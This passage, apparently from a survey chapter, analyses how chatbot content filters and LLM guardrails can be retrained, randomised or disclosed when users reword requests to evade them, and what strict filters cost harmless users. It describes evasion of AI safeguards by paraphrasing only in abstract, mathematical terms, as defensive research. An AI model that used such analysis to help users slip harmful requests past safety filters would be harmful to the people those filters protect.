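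Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if it is the best one for the data it attracts, and performatively optimal if it is the best one after accounting for how people respond to it. In the example, every threshold from 0.60 to 0.70 is stable, but only 0.70 is optimal. A stable filter therefore has no external regret on its own log, though it may have a lot of Stackelberg regret. Starting with a strict filter doesn't help either. At 0.80, the filter wrongly refuses harmless requests that start between 0.50 and 0.59. A threshold of 0.50 would have made no mistakes on that log, so the operator deploys it, and the threshold slowly rises to 0.60 again.

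The framework also covers predictions that change the outcome itself. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, a coin's true bias is μ + εθ, where θ is the predicted bias. With μ and ε both 0.2, the stable prediction is 0.25, because predicting 0.25 produces a bias of 0.25. The optimal prediction is 0.33, which overstates the true bias but makes the coin easier to predict by pushing it further from even odds. With a content filter, by contrast, users change only the wording of a request, and its harmfulness stays fixed.

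### When retraining converges

The main theorem of Perdomo and colleagues assumes a limit on how much the data change in response to the model. A population has sensitivity ε if changing the model's parameters by one unit moves the data by at most ε on average. The training loss must also be smooth and strongly convex, meaning that its slope changes by at most β per unit change in the parameters or the data, and its curvature is at least γ. If ε is less than γ/β, retraining converges to a single stable model, and each round multiplies the remaining distance by at most εβ/γ. If that factor is 0.5, ten rounds shrink the distance about a thousandfold. Every stable model also lies within 2Lε/γ of every optimal one, where L limits how fast the loss changes with the data, so this bound is tighter when the data respond more weakly.

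Without these conditions, retraining may never settle. In another of their examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least one half and 1 otherwise, so the retrained prediction alternates between 0 and 1 forever. They also show that convergence can fail if any one of the theorem's assumptions does not hold.

Individual users in the all-or-nothing model respond in jumps, but the population may not. With evenly spread scores, raising the threshold by a small amount moves the submitted scores by only about 0.4 of that amount on average, so the sensitivity condition could hold. The theorem does not cover the example because a count of mistakes is neither smooth nor strongly convex. An operator could meet both requirements by training with a logistic loss and a penalty on large weights, but the responses would still have to be weak enough. Bunched requests are a greater difficulty.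 If half of all users start at 0.45, they can reach a threshold of 0.65 but not 0.66. Raising the threshold by that 0.01 moves the average score by about 0.1, and a smaller step across the same point would give an even higher sensitivity.

Podimata explains in *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* that performative prediction assumes the data change smoothly with the model, rather than working out users' responses from their goals and the effort of rephrasing. The operator therefore does not have to model users, but Perdomo and colleagues also assume that the same model always attracts the same data. That assumption would fail if a new paraphrasing tool appeared, because the same filter would then attract different requests.

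*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) drops the requirement that the model's influence be small. In its basic case, the average outcome for an input is *a* times a "stable signal", which the model does not affect, plus *b* times the deployed model's prediction. Fitting by least squares with a penalty *p* on large predictions multiplies their distance from the fixed point by *b*/(1 + *p*) each round. If *a* is 1 and *b* is 3, the distance triples every round without a penalty. With a penalty of 5, it halves, and the predictions settle at one third of the stable signal, so they rank inputs correctly. Hardt also lets the model's influence vary from round to round. With a large enough penalty, the effect of the starting model then fades, although the models may never settle.

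Hardt's result doesn't carry over easily to filters. It allows deployment to change how often each input occurs, but requires that no input disappear entirely. In the threshold example, a filter set at 0.70 leaves no requests between 0.50 and 0.69. The share of harmful requests at a given score also jumps when the threshold is set to that score, whereas in Hardt's basic model, the outcome changes in proportion to the prediction.

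Small batches add another source of error. In *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity*, Kabra and Patel (2024) study a regression in which the average of the data moves by μ for each unit of change in the model. With N samples per round, the expected squared distance from the stable model levels off at dσ²/(N(1 − μ²)), where d is the number of parameters and σ is the spread of the data in each dimension. With one parameter, a spread of 1, μ = 0.5 and batches of 100, the typical distance levels off at about 0.12, however many rounds the operator runs. The operator can remove this error by increasing the batch size with the logarithm of the round number, or by keeping the batch size fixed and adding a growing penalty on departures from the previous model.

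Kabra and Patel also show how much worse a stable model can be than the optimal one. If the spread of the data also changes with the model, by s per unit, the stable model's loss exceeds the optimal model's by a fraction s²/(1 − μ)². With s and μ both 0.5, the stable model has twice the loss. A penalty of exactly the right size corrects this, but calculating it requires knowing how the data respond to the model. They leave classification, which is what a filter does, as an open problem.

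### Retraining a language-model guardrail

Zhu and Han (2026), in *Performative Scenario Optimization*, apply the idea to a guardrail, a filter that screens prompts for a language model. The operator wants a linear filter that classifies all but a tolerated share of requests correctly and by some margin, and chooses the one with the smallest weights. A "performative solution" is a filter that solves this problem for the requests it attracts. It is a fixed point, because retraining on those requests returns the same filter.

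Unlike the stable threshold of 0.60, a performative solution with a 5 per cent tolerance keeps its errors to 5 per cent, because the tolerance applies to the requests that users write for the filter in use. It may not be the smallest-weight filter that could do so, since retraining doesn't account for how users would respond to other filters. The proof that a solution exists also assumes that requests never concentrate on any candidate filter's boundary, which is false when users are all-or-nothing.

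Retraining converges if a one-unit change in the deployed filter changes the next filter by at most K, where K is below 1. Zhu and Han explain that K rises when requests respond more strongly to the filter, and falls when the objective has more curvature or the tolerance leaves more slack. They give no formula for K and do not estimate it for the guardrail, so an operator couldn't check the condition. Their derivation of K also seems incomplete. It bounds a difference in the objective by a multiple of the change in the deployed filter, and strong convexity turns this into a bound on the squared distance between the next filters. For small changes, this bound is too weak to prove convergence, so K below 1 is best read as an assumption.

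#### What 90 samples guarantee

The operator cannot calculate the error rate exactly, so Zhu and Han use the "scenario" method. The operator draws N requests under the current filter and picks the smallest-weight filter that gets all of them right. Let v be the tolerated share of errors, q the accepted chance that the procedure fails, and d the number of parameters. The sample is large enough if

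Σ C(N, i) vⁱ (1 − v)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ q, summing over i from 0 to d − 1,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i requests out of N.

With one parameter, only the first term remains, and the condition is (1 − v)ᴺ ≤ q. To be 99 per cent confident that the error rate is at most 5 per cent, the operator needs 0.95ᴺ ≤ 0.01, so 90 samples are enough. For example, a filter might block every request that scores at or below a threshold, with the operator choosing the lowest threshold that blocks all 90 sampled harmful requests. That threshold can miss more than 5 per cent of harmful requests only if no sampled request came from the highest-scoring 5 per cent, and the chance of that is 0.95⁹⁰, just under 1 per cent. The same guarantee takes 130 samples with two parameters, about 2,500 with 100 and about 21,500 with 1,000. The guarantee also requires the filter to classify every sampled request correctly,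 so it doesn't cover batches in which a nurse and a poisoner send the same text.

The guarantee holds only for requests that users write for the current filter. In the threshold example, two fifths of harmful requests score exactly 0.50 when the threshold is 0.50. A sample of 90 will almost certainly include one, so the operator moves the threshold to 0.51. That would have blocked every harmful request written for the old filter, but after deployment 38 per cent of harmful requests get through.

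If the operator continues with batches large enough to contain every score, the threshold rises by 0.01 per round until it reaches 0.70 and blocks every harmful request. The next batch contains no harmful request scoring above 0.49, so the lowest threshold that blocks them all is 0.50. The operator discards the perfect filter after one round, and the threshold starts rising again. The condition on K excludes this cycle, because changing the deployed threshold from 0.69 to 0.70 changes the next one from 0.70 to 0.50, which would require K to be at least 20.

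#### The sampling schedule

Zhu and Han prove that retraining on samples converges with probability one if the batch in round t grows in proportion to d + ln t. The chance that a batch is misleading falls exponentially with its size, so logarithmic growth is enough to keep the number of misleading batches finite. Perdomo and colleagues' more general guarantee needs far larger batches, whose size grows exponentially with the number of features. In Zhu and Han's result, however, the remaining error shrinks only as √(d/N), so halving it takes a batch four times as large. Once the logarithm dominates the batch size, that means going from round 100 to round 100 million, for example.

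The proof also assumes that the filter chosen from samples approaches the exact solution as batches grow, which is false in the threshold case. The exact solution with a 5 per cent tolerance lets the highest-scoring 5 per cent of harmful requests pass, while the sampled threshold must block every harmful request in the batch. Larger batches push the sampled threshold towards the highest harmful score, making the filter stricter than the stated tolerance requires. Tightening the tolerance as batches grow might fix the mismatch, but it would also change the target.

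#### The experiment

Zhu and Han illustrate the method with a linear support vector machine, a classifier fitted to leave the widest gap between two classes, trained on text embeddings. Simulated attackers shift the embeddings of their prompts in response to each filter, which stands in for using a language model to recast a harmful request as a hypothetical or academic question. Plots show the attackers' prompts moving, the filter's weights approaching a fixed point and the batch size growing logarithmically. The paper names neither the dataset nor the embedding model and reports no rates of missed attacks or needless refusals. Convergence alone is weak evidence that the final filter is good, since the threshold of 0.60 is also a fixed point.

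The attackers' formula also appears to have the wrong sign. As printed, it has attackers maximise the label times the filter's score, which makes their prompts easier to block because a harmful prompt's label is −1. The later calculation uses the same sign, so rewording makes the error tolerance easier to meet. If the simulation followed the printed formula, it did not test evasion. With the sign corrected, the attackers would resemble the score-maximising users in Dong and colleagues' model.

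*Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) offers a similar certificate for a different kind of filter, a general-purpose language model that judges requests according to a system prompt. The operator generates a pool of prompts and looks for the one that blocks the fewest harmless requests, while a statistical test limits the share of missed attacks. The test does not depend on the shape of the data's distribution. But testing on attacks aimed at one prompt can't certify how well a replacement prompt will perform once attackers have adapted to the replacement.

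### Reweighting several safety models

An operator with several filters can update how much it relies on each instead of retraining any of them. Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2024), in *AEGIS*, did this with language models that they had trained to recognise unsafe content. Each model starts with a weight of 1. For each request, the system picks a model at random in proportion to the weights and uses its verdict. When feedback arrives, it updates every model's weight w by the rule

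w ← w · exp(−ηl),

where l is that model's loss on the request and η is the learning rate. Ghosh and colleagues used η = 0.05, so a mistake with a loss of 1 cuts a model's weight by about 5 per cent.

With a suitable learning rate, the expected regret after T requests is at most of order √(T log K), where K is the number of models. For three models and a million requests, √(T ln K) is about 1,050, or roughly one extra mistake per thousand requests, apart from a constant factor. But the rule can be slow to shift weight from one model to another. A model that has made 100 fewer mistakes than its rival has about 150 times the weight, and it keeps the larger weight until it has made 100 more mistakes than the rival from that point on. Ghosh and colleagues also tried adding noise to the weights so that the system would switch more readily.

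The bound uses external regret, which doesn't account for how users would have reworded their requests against another model or another set of weights. This matters because Ghosh and colleagues propose short feedback periods between long periods in which the best model so far works alone. In the earlier example, 100 users, half of them harmful, all reword their requests to score exactly 0.60. Suppose the best model so far is the 0.60 threshold from that example, and the alternative is a threshold of 0.70. In the next feedback period, the first model wrongly allows the harmful half, and the second would wrongly block the harmless half. Their losses are equal, so the weights don't favor switching, even though the second model would make no mistakes once users had adapted to it.

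Ghosh and colleagues' experiment could not reveal this problem because no user reworded prompts in response to the weights. They fed the system prompts one at a time from a fixed moderation dataset, with GPT-4 providing feedback, and found that the system approached the performance of the best model. They tested individual models against two known methods of generating jailbreaks, but left tests of the full system under attack to future work.

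### When a richer filter does worse

Adding features or parameters to a filter can't raise its lowest achievable error on fixed data, because the operator can always ignore the additions. Handina and Mazumdar (2024), in *Understanding Model Selection for Learning in Strategic Environments*, prove that this reasoning can fail once people respond to the model, even with unlimited data.

In one of their examples, some people object to a model's use of certain features and send random data if the model uses them. Suppose a chatbot's filter is wrong about 10 per cent of requests when it reads only the current message and 5 per cent when it also reads the user's past conversations. If 30 per cent of users react to the second filter by sending noise, and it is wrong about half of that noise, its error rate rises to 18.5 per cent. With these figures, the simpler filter is better if more than a ninth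 of users react this way.

Their general theorem concerns a Nash equilibrium, where the model and people's behaviour are each the best reply to the other. Suppose some other pair of choices would leave the operator better off and the population no worse off. Then, under conditions that guarantee a single equilibrium, the operator can gain by giving up some of its options. This cannot happen in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss. It also cannot happen if the operator takes people's responses into account before committing to a filter, because a larger set of filters still contains the best filter from the smaller set.

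An operator who retrains in rounds makes no such commitment. Zhu and Han show that their fixed point is a Nash equilibrium between the filter and its users, so the risk applies to retraining. In the threshold example, an operator who can use any threshold and starts by allowing everything ends at 0.60 and misclassifies 10 per cent of requests. An operator restricted to thresholds of at least 0.70 who starts at 0.70, the most permissive available, stays there and makes no mistakes.

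Finding a helpful restriction is harder. In their proof, Handina and Mazumdar construct one from the population's payoffs, which an operator rarely knows. They also give a procedure that tries several sets of models, runs each until it is close to equilibrium and discards those that are clearly worse. The number of interactions it needs grows slightly faster than the number of sets, but the guarantee assumes that both sides adjust by small steps towards a unique equilibrium. On a chatbot, each trial would also expose real users to a filter that might be worse.

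### Steering by results

An operator can also adjust a filter without refitting it to the log, by measuring the effects since the last change and using them to choose the next one, as a thermostat does. Tessa, Tardelli and colleagues tested this in *Control-Theoretic Content Moderation* (2026) on a simulated social platform with 10,000 users over 100 time steps, repeating each test ten times. For every post, the moderator could do nothing, warn the user, make the post less visible, remove it or ban the user. The moderator aimed to reduce harmfulness to a target level while keeping activity and engagement at their unmoderated levels.

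Tessa and colleagues tried two controllers. The PID controller reacts to the current gap from the targets, the accumulated gap and how fast the gap is changing. The MPC controller predicts the effects of each possible action and picks the action with the lowest expected loss. The loss below is the sum of squared deviations from the three targets, so lower is better.

| Moderator | Ordinary conditions | Temporary surge of harmful posts |
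|---|---|---|
| PID | 0.061 | 0.649 |
| MPC | 0.080 | 0.908 |
| Action matched to each post's severity | 0.315 | 1.241 |
| No moderation | 0.462 | 1.324 |
| Removal above an adjustable threshold | 0.589 | 1.267 |
| Removal above a fixed threshold | 0.645 | 1.263 |

Feedback alone did not produce the gains. The moderator with an adjustable removal threshold also reacted to the state of the platform, yet in ordinary conditions it did worse than no moderation because removals cut activity and engagement. The two controllers, MPC and PID, could choose milder actions and weigh all three targets. MPC never banned anyone in ordinary conditions, and PID did so only briefly at the start.

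The comparison favours the controllers because they optimised the targets used to score them and knew the probabilities of each action's effects. Tessa and colleagues acknowledge that a real moderator would have to learn these probabilities. The simulated users also differ from people who reword requests to a chatbot. Warnings and removals usually make the simulated users less harmful, and none of them disguise posts to avoid detection. The simulation therefore supports feedback control for moderation in general but does not test it against rewording.

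The threshold example suggests that the approach could still help there. Suppose the operator raises the threshold by 0.01 whenever the filter has passed more harmful requests than it has refused harmless ones, and lowers it by 0.01 when the reverse is true. At 0.60, where retraining stops, 10 per cent of requests are harmful ones that pass and the filter refuses no harmless ones, so the operator raises the threshold until it reaches 0.70. Starting from 0.80, where all the mistakes are needless refusals, the operator lowers it to 0.70. Like the earlier rule for raising a threshold after each mistake, this one needs a filter with a single score. With several features, the operator can't tell from the counts of the two kinds of mistake which weights to change.

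## Disclosing, hiding or randomising the filter

Most of the guarantees so far assume that users know exactly which filter they face. An operator may prefer to keep the filter secret, because users can't tailor a request to a filter they don't know.

In the one-score example with 100 equally common scores and a budget of 0.20, secrecy can eliminate the filter's mistakes or cause them. A threshold of 0.50 misclassifies 20 per cent of requests when users know it, but none when users know nothing about the filter and nobody rewords. A threshold of 0.70 misclassifies none when users know it. But if they believe the threshold is still 0.50, harmless users who start between 0.50 and 0.69 send their requests unchanged, and the filter blocks those requests, which make up 20 per cent of the total.

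The operator therefore needs to know what users believe, and secrecy makes those beliefs harder to predict. In *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026) credit this point to a 2021 paper by Ghalme and co-authors and study a compromise between disclosure and secrecy.

### Announcing several possible filters

In one model, the operator announces a set of possible filters and privately uses one of them. Users don't know how likely each filter is to be the one in use. They are cautious and reword a request only if the new version would pass every filter in the set.

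Suppose the real threshold is 0.50 but the operator announces only that it lies between 0.50 and 0.90. A harmful user whose request scores 0.45 would have to reach 0.90 to be sure of passing. That is too far, so the user sends the original request and the filter blocks it. A harmless user at 0.55 can't reach 0.90 either, but the original request passes. The filter makes no mistakes, although harmless users between 0.70 and 0.89 reword their requests unnecessarily. A known threshold of 0.70 is just as accurate. Hikri and Rosenfeld conclude that uncertainty about the threshold alone has only a limited effect.

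When users know a linear filter, its accuracy can't exceed what the best linear filter would achieve if nobody reworded. The operator can do better by telling users only that the filter is one of a set of linear filters. To be certain of passing, a text must then pass every filter in the set, and the texts that do so form a region with corners, which no single linear filter can produce. Hikri and Rosenfeld describe an employer who announces that an interview will test either problem-solving or knowledge of algorithms. Candidates who are weak in one area must prepare for both or give up. A chatbot's operator could similarly announce that the filter checks either the stated purpose or the amount of technical detail, which would deter harmful users who can disguise only one of them. Adding filters to the set never makes it easier to be certain of passing, so the model also includes a regulator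 who limits how vague the operator may be.

This depends on users being cautious. Hikri and Rosenfeld intend the model for people who will work to be sure of a good result rather than rely on luck, and their experiments use simulated users. Someone who can easily try another wording on a chatbot doesn't need to be sure the first one will pass. In the one-score example, a user who can raise a score in steps of 0.01 up to 0.20 can find the lowest passing score in at most five more attempts by halving the range each time.

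### Users who rely on past filters

In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, Shao, Xie and Yang (2025) study how hiding the filter changes the number of mistakes it makes when users learn from experience. Users never see the current filter but know all the earlier ones, much as college applicants know the cutoff scores of previous years. For each text they could send, they take a weighted average of how past filters would have treated it. Each filter's weight is multiplied by a factor γ for every round that has passed. If γ is near 0, almost all the weight falls on the last filter, and if it is near 1, all past filters count about equally. Users then send the text with the highest average.

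Suppose a service has a plain question for every topic, and users can add either "for a class" or "for work" to it. The perfect filter accepts "for a class" on every topic but one, where it accepts only "for work", and the operator doesn't know which topic is the exception. If the operator discloses its filter, it can accept "for a class" on every topic until one mistake identifies the exception. It then changes the rule for that topic, and users adapt at once.

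Without disclosure, harmless users with the plain question keep adding "for a class" because it has always worked, and the corrected filter refuses them. If the old rule was in force for a long time and everyone now asks about this topic, the next 7 users make this error when γ is 0.9, and the next 69 when γ is 0.99. The operator can't accept both additions, because harmful users on this topic may start with "for a class".

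Hiding the filter also removes useful information, because a blocked request is no longer certain to be the original. Users who are guessing may reword a request and still be blocked, so the blocked text could have come from any of several originals. Shao, Xie and Yang isolate this effect by studying users who know the filter but may reword even when nothing they can send will pass. As before, L is the Littlestone dimension of the candidate list, D is the largest number of rewordings of any request, D′ is the largest number of requests that users can turn into the same text, and N is the number of candidates.

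| What users know | Mistakes some method guarantees | Mistakes no deterministic method can avoid in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| the current filter, and they reword only if it works | order L·D log D | order L·D |
| the current filter, but they may reword in vain | order L·D·D′ log(D·D′) | order L·D·D′ |
| only past filters | order L·D·D′ log(D·D′)/(1 − γ), or N if that is smaller | order L/(1 − γ), or N if that is smaller; order L·D·D′ as γ approaches 0 |

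With L = 1 and D = D′ = 50, unsuccessful rewording raises the unavoidable number from about 50 to about 2,500. It is not known whether the factors D′ and 1/(1 − γ) can both apply in full at once.

The operator has to learn slowly to reach the guarantee in the last row. It keeps each filter until the filter has made 12 mistakes if γ is 0.9, or 111 if γ is 0.99, and learns only from the last of them. By then, at least two thirds of the weight in users' averages is on the current filter, so anyone who can pass will choose a text that passes.

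Another method makes at most 2N mistakes, whatever γ is. It allows any text that at least one remaining candidate allows, and removes candidates only when a harmful request gets through. It therefore allows every text that the perfect filter allows, in every round, so users can rely on those texts passing. A cautious operator would find this method very lenient.

These bounds are a weaker argument against secrecy than they first appear. They describe the worst case when a perfect filter exists and the operator doesn't randomise. The model also leaves out the main benefit of secrecy, which is to deter rewording, because it assumes that users reword however poor their odds are. In practice, a user who weighed the effort against the likely gain would not reword if the effort were equivalent to 0.6 of the value of an answer and the chance of success were one half.

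Users in the model know how every past filter would have treated every text they could send. A chatbot user who sees only answers and refusals also knows much less than this. They know what happened to a few of their own messages, and perhaps some that other people have posted, but have no record for most wordings. Chatbot users can also try again straight away, while the model allows each user only one text. A series of failed attempts gives the operator evidence that a single submission doesn't, possibly including the original request. This could make up for some of the lost clue, but no theorem here covers it.

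### Users who learn by trial

Shao, Xie and Yang also consider users who experiment, as many standard learning algorithms do, mostly sending the wording with the best record but sometimes trying another. In their example, users can add either of two reasons to a plain question, and each of two candidate filters accepts a different one. Although one candidate is perfect, the number of mistakes after T users grows at least in proportion to √T.

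A common setting is for each user to pick a wording at random with probability 1/√T, where T is the number of users. With a million users, this probability is 0.001. If there are two wordings, a user picks the worse one this way with probability 0.0005. The proof counts mistakes only among the last half-million users, so it counts about 250. Even a perfect filter can't prevent a harmless user from trying a wording that it blocks, so no finite mistake bound is possible if users keep experimenting this way. In practice this may matter little, since 250 mistakes are only 0.05 per cent of half a million requests.

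Shao, Xie and Yang don't prove a general guarantee for users who learn. The usual test of a learner compares its choices with the best fixed choice in hindsight. This requires the same options every time, but here the available rewordings depend on the original request. The usual guarantees also weaken as the number of options grows, and the number of possible texts is enormous.

### Hiding or revealing a random draw

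An operator can also draw a filter at random for each user. Ahmadi, Blum and Yang distinguish two ways of doing this. The operator can tell the user only the probabilities and draw the filter after the user submits a request, or it can draw the filter first and show it to the user, who then responds to it. In both models, the opponent who picks the next user knows only the probabilities.

Suppose users can add reason A or reason B to a plain question, or drop a reason, but can't swap one for the other. Filter A allows only requests with reason A, filter B allows only those with reason B, and the operator tosses a fair coin to choose between them.

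| User | Draw after the user responds | Draw revealed first |
|---|---|---|
| harmless, starts with the plain question | guesses a reason, blocked half the time | adds the accepted reason, always allowed |
| harmful, starts with reason A | allowed half the time | allowed half the time |

Revealing the randomly drawn filter before users give a reason helps the harmless user, who no longer has to guess, but doesn't help the harmful one. With 50 reasons and 50 equally likely filters, the harmless user fails 98 per cent of the time if the operator draws the filter after the user gives a reason, and never fails if the operator reveals it first. The harmful user passes 2 per cent of the time either way.

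The hidden draw fails whatever probabilities the operator chooses. The opponent can treat any text that passes at least half the time as allowed, and choose users as it would against a deterministic method. The operator is then wrong with probability at least one half each time, while at most one of the D candidates is wrong.

The operator therefore makes at least D/2 mistakes for each one the best candidate makes, compared with D for a deterministic method. If rewording cancels just over half the value of an answer, the lower bound is D/4. With 50 reasons, these bounds are 25 and 12.5. The deterministic biased vote comes within a constant factor of these lower bounds, so the operator gains little from hidden randomness.

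Revealing the draw allows a bound that does not depend on D. The table gives the order of the Stackelberg regret, without constant factors, for a million users and 1,000 candidates.

| How the operator learns | Regret | With these numbers |
|---|---|---|
| only from the result of the filter it drew | √(TN ln N) | 83,000 |
| by sometimes allowing everything, if the opponent fixes all users in advance | T^(2/3) (ln N)^(1/3) | 19,000 |
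| by sometimes allowing everything, if the opponent reacts to the operator | T^(3/4) (ln TN)^(1/4) | 67,000 |
| from refusals as well, if the opponent reacts | √(T ln N) | 2,600 |

Ahmadi, Blum and Yang proved the first three bounds. Their second method divides the users into blocks and picks one user at random in each. The operator tells that user that every request will pass, and so sees the original request and can work out how every candidate filter would have done. But with the numbers in the table, about 19,000 people would get an answer whatever they asked.

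The last row comes from Hutton, Melrod and Shao in *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification*. When users know the filter, a blocked request is an original, and their method also uses this. Candidates that would also have blocked the request lose weight if it was harmless and gain weight if it was harmful. The adjustment is roughly inversely proportional to the chance that the round would reveal the original, so that originals the operator seldom sees still count in full. The operator now allows everything for only about 2,600 of the million users. The regret is of the same order as the best possible when nobody rewords, so in this model rewording increases it by at most a constant factor.

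Hutton and colleagues also consider an operator that deploys only filters from its list. If no filter on the list allows everything, the operator never has to answer every request. With the same numbers, this operator's worst-case regret is at least of order 3,600, and a method that learns only from refusals achieves regret of order 23,000. So an operator that won't knowingly answer harmful requests in order to learn still has a useful guarantee, though a weaker one.

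#### When one candidate is perfect

Randomisation has limited benefit when one candidate is perfect. Hutton and colleagues give a method whose expected number of mistakes is of order √(T·L log D), and prove that no method can do better than the smaller of √(TL) and L·D in the worst case. This was the first lower bound to cover randomised methods. With more than L·D² users, the bound matches the order of the deterministic lower bound, L·D. For L = 1 and D = 50, that happens after 2,500 users.

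In the paper's hardest case, a harmful user can give any of N reasons except one, and the perfect filter accepts only that one. Every other candidate filter lets the user through, and each mistake rules out only one candidate. In the 50-reason example, by contrast, each harmful user gets past only one candidate. The operator could identify the perfect filter by allowing everything once and seeing the original request. To prevent this, the opponent watches the probabilities and sends a harmful user who reveals nothing whenever a filter that allows everything becomes likely enough.

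For text, randomisation could remain useful much longer. If D is a million, the deterministic and randomised limits meet only after a trillion users. With a million candidates and a million users, Hutton and colleagues' method for finite lists makes about 3,700 mistakes, ignoring constants, while trying the candidates one by one could produce a mistake on nearly every user. With only 1,000 candidates, trying them one by one is better because it makes at most 999 mistakes.

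#### Who the opponent is

Ahmadi, Blum and Yang explain why revealing the randomly drawn filter helps the operator. They distinguish the users from an opponent who chooses which users arrive and wants the operator to fail. Users only want to pass, and the operator can predict their responses when they know the filter. The operator should therefore show the drawn filter to the user but hide it from the opponent.

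The theorems assume that the original request is fixed before the filter is randomly drawn. On a chatbot, the same person may both choose the original request and rephrase it. Someone who would be satisfied with any of several harmful answers can look at the revealed filter and then choose the question it handles worst. Without the assumption, an opponent can again force a mistake in every round, as with a deterministic method.

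### What a refusal message reveals

A refusal can disclose part of the filter. A user who gets a bare refusal learns only that one wording failed, while one who gets an explanation can learn what to change. Suppose a chatbot tells the nurse from the first section that her question about lethal doses lacked a clinical context. She can add one truthful sentence saying that she treats overdoses, but a poisoner who reads the same message can falsely claim to work on a hospital ward.

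Explaining a refusal helps the operator if harmless users can act on the explanation more easily than harmful ones. The safest explanations are therefore those that a harmful user can't follow without making the answer useless to them. For example, if the chatbot explains that it won't write code that locks other people's files, an attacker can comply only by giving up the function they wanted. Explanations may also improve the log, because harmless users who know why their request was refused have less reason to try rewordings that won't work.

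Research on users has mostly measured how refusals make people feel. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 participants rated a chatbot's responses over 18 interactions. Some saw no refusals, and the others saw few or many, with or without explanations. Explanations raised satisfaction with refusals when refusals were rare, but not when they were frequent. Participants also preferred false answers to refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than true ones.

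The chatbot in this experiment refused because it lacked information or found conflicting information, so the results apply to content filters only by analogy. They suggest that better messages won't make up for a filter that refuses too often. The study measured satisfaction and perceived accuracy, so it doesn't show whether an explanation helps a harmless user find a wording that passes.

Nahar and colleagues also review earlier work, including a study in which Wester and co-authors found that brief refusals frustrated people more than informative ones did. In another, Zheng and co-authors found that people viewed explained refusals more favourably than direct ones but still preferred an answer. *Beyond Compliance* (2026) notes that reactions can also depend on tone, such as how humanlike the language is, and that explanations for refusing forbidden material appeal to ethical norms. These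 appeals may justify the refusal, but they give a user who means no harm little idea of what to change.

Random decisions are harder to explain. If the operator draws the filter at random after users submit their requests, two people can send the same question in the same minute and get different decisions. The operator can truthfully tell the person who was refused that the refusal was due to chance, and the only useful advice is to try again. Harmful users can also try again, and if a harmful request has a 10 per cent chance of passing on each fresh draw, someone who sends it ten times has a 65 per cent chance of getting an answer.

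If the operator reveals which filter was randomly drawn, it can give users more useful information, because it can tell each of them what the current filter accepts. But the operator may have to ask one nurse about her ward and the next about her qualifications, for no reason connected with either of them. If it sometimes allows every request in order to learn, it may also have to explain to someone harmed by an answer that it let the request through on purpose.

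## What a strict filter costs harmless users

In the one-score example, a threshold of 0.70 makes no mistakes only because harmless users who start between 0.50 and 0.69 reword their requests. Mistake bounds and regret don't count that effort. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) calls this effort social burden and shows that an operator who wants more accuracy has to impose more of it.

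### How the burden grows

The social burden of a filter f is the average cost of getting a harmless request through it:

B(f) = E[ min c(x, x′) | x is harmless ],

where x is the original request, c(x, x′) is the cost of changing it to x′, and the minimum covers every x′ that f allows. A request that already passes adds nothing. A request that its author would abandon still adds the full cost of passing, even if this exceeds the value of an answer. Milli and colleagues prefer this measure because it doesn't assume that people respond perfectly.

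The table applies it to the 100 equally common scores used earlier, with a cost of 5 per point of score and an answer worth 1.

| Threshold | Requests misjudged | Social burden |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 20% | 0 |
| 0.60 | 10% | 0.055 |
| 0.70 | 0% | 0.21 |
| 0.80 | 10% | 0.465 |

Raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.60 corrects mistakes on 10 per cent of requests and adds 0.055 to the burden. Raising it again to 0.70 corrects as many mistakes but adds 0.155, because more people have to reword and many of them have to change their requests more. Raising it beyond 0.70 reduces accuracy and increases the burden.

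Milli and colleagues prove in general that as the threshold rises, accuracy after rewording climbs to a peak and then declines, while the burden on harmless users never falls. The peak is at or above the threshold that would be best if nobody reworded, so any threshold that gives higher accuracy after rewording than that one also imposes a greater burden. An operator who minimises Stackelberg regret aims for the peak, which has the highest burden of all the thresholds worth considering.

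The proof assumes that the effort needed to change an input depends only on how likely the old and new inputs are to deserve acceptance, and that making an input look worse takes no effort. Under these assumptions, any filter is equivalent to a threshold on that likelihood. For text, they would mean that a user could swap a question about tax for an equally innocent one about gardening with no effort. The theorem therefore describes a chatbot's filter only if a single score captures everything that matters about a request. If some changes are harder for harmful users than for harmless ones, choosing better features could reduce both the filter's mistakes and the burden on harmless users.

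Milli and colleagues recommend a threshold between the two extremes in many cases, such as when users need time to learn how to game the filter. They also show that the Nash equilibria form an interval of thresholds ending at the most accurate one, which imposes the most burden. In the one-score example, the equilibria are the thresholds from 0.60 to 0.70 at which retraining can stop. Stopping at 0.60 reduces the burden by about three quarters, although it looked like a failure when only mistakes counted.

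The case for the strictest threshold also assumes that users reword their requests perfectly. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* proves that this assumption leads to decision rules with the highest social burden within a broad class of models of behaviour. Suppose only half the harmless users and half the harmful users know how to reword. At a threshold of 0.70, the filter refuses harmless users between 0.50 and 0.69 who can't reword, or 10 per cent of all requests. At 0.50, it admits harmful users between 0.30 and 0.49 who can reword, also 10 per cent. Every threshold in between leads to just as many mistakes, so the operator may as well use 0.50, which imposes no burden on harmless users.

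### Who bears it

The same filter can burden one group of harmless users more than another. Milli and colleagues call this difference the social gap, and prove that raising the threshold widens it in one of the two cases they study and never narrows it in the other.

In the first case, one group's deserving members tend to look less deserving. Milli and colleagues give the example of grammatical errors in job applications. Careless applicants make them, but so do careful applicants writing in a second language. The proof for this case also requires a condition on costs, which holds when cost is proportional to distance. In the second case, the groups look the same, but every change costs one group κ times as much as the other, so the gap between their burdens is κ − 1 times the burden of the lower-cost group.

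If rewording takes one group of chatbot users twice as much effort as it takes others, and their limit on rephrasing is half as high, the gap between the groups is 0.055 at a threshold of 0.60 and 0.21 at 0.70. At 0.70, users in the first group who start between 0.50 and 0.59 can't rephrase enough to reach the threshold, so the filter refuses a fifth of the group's harmless requests.

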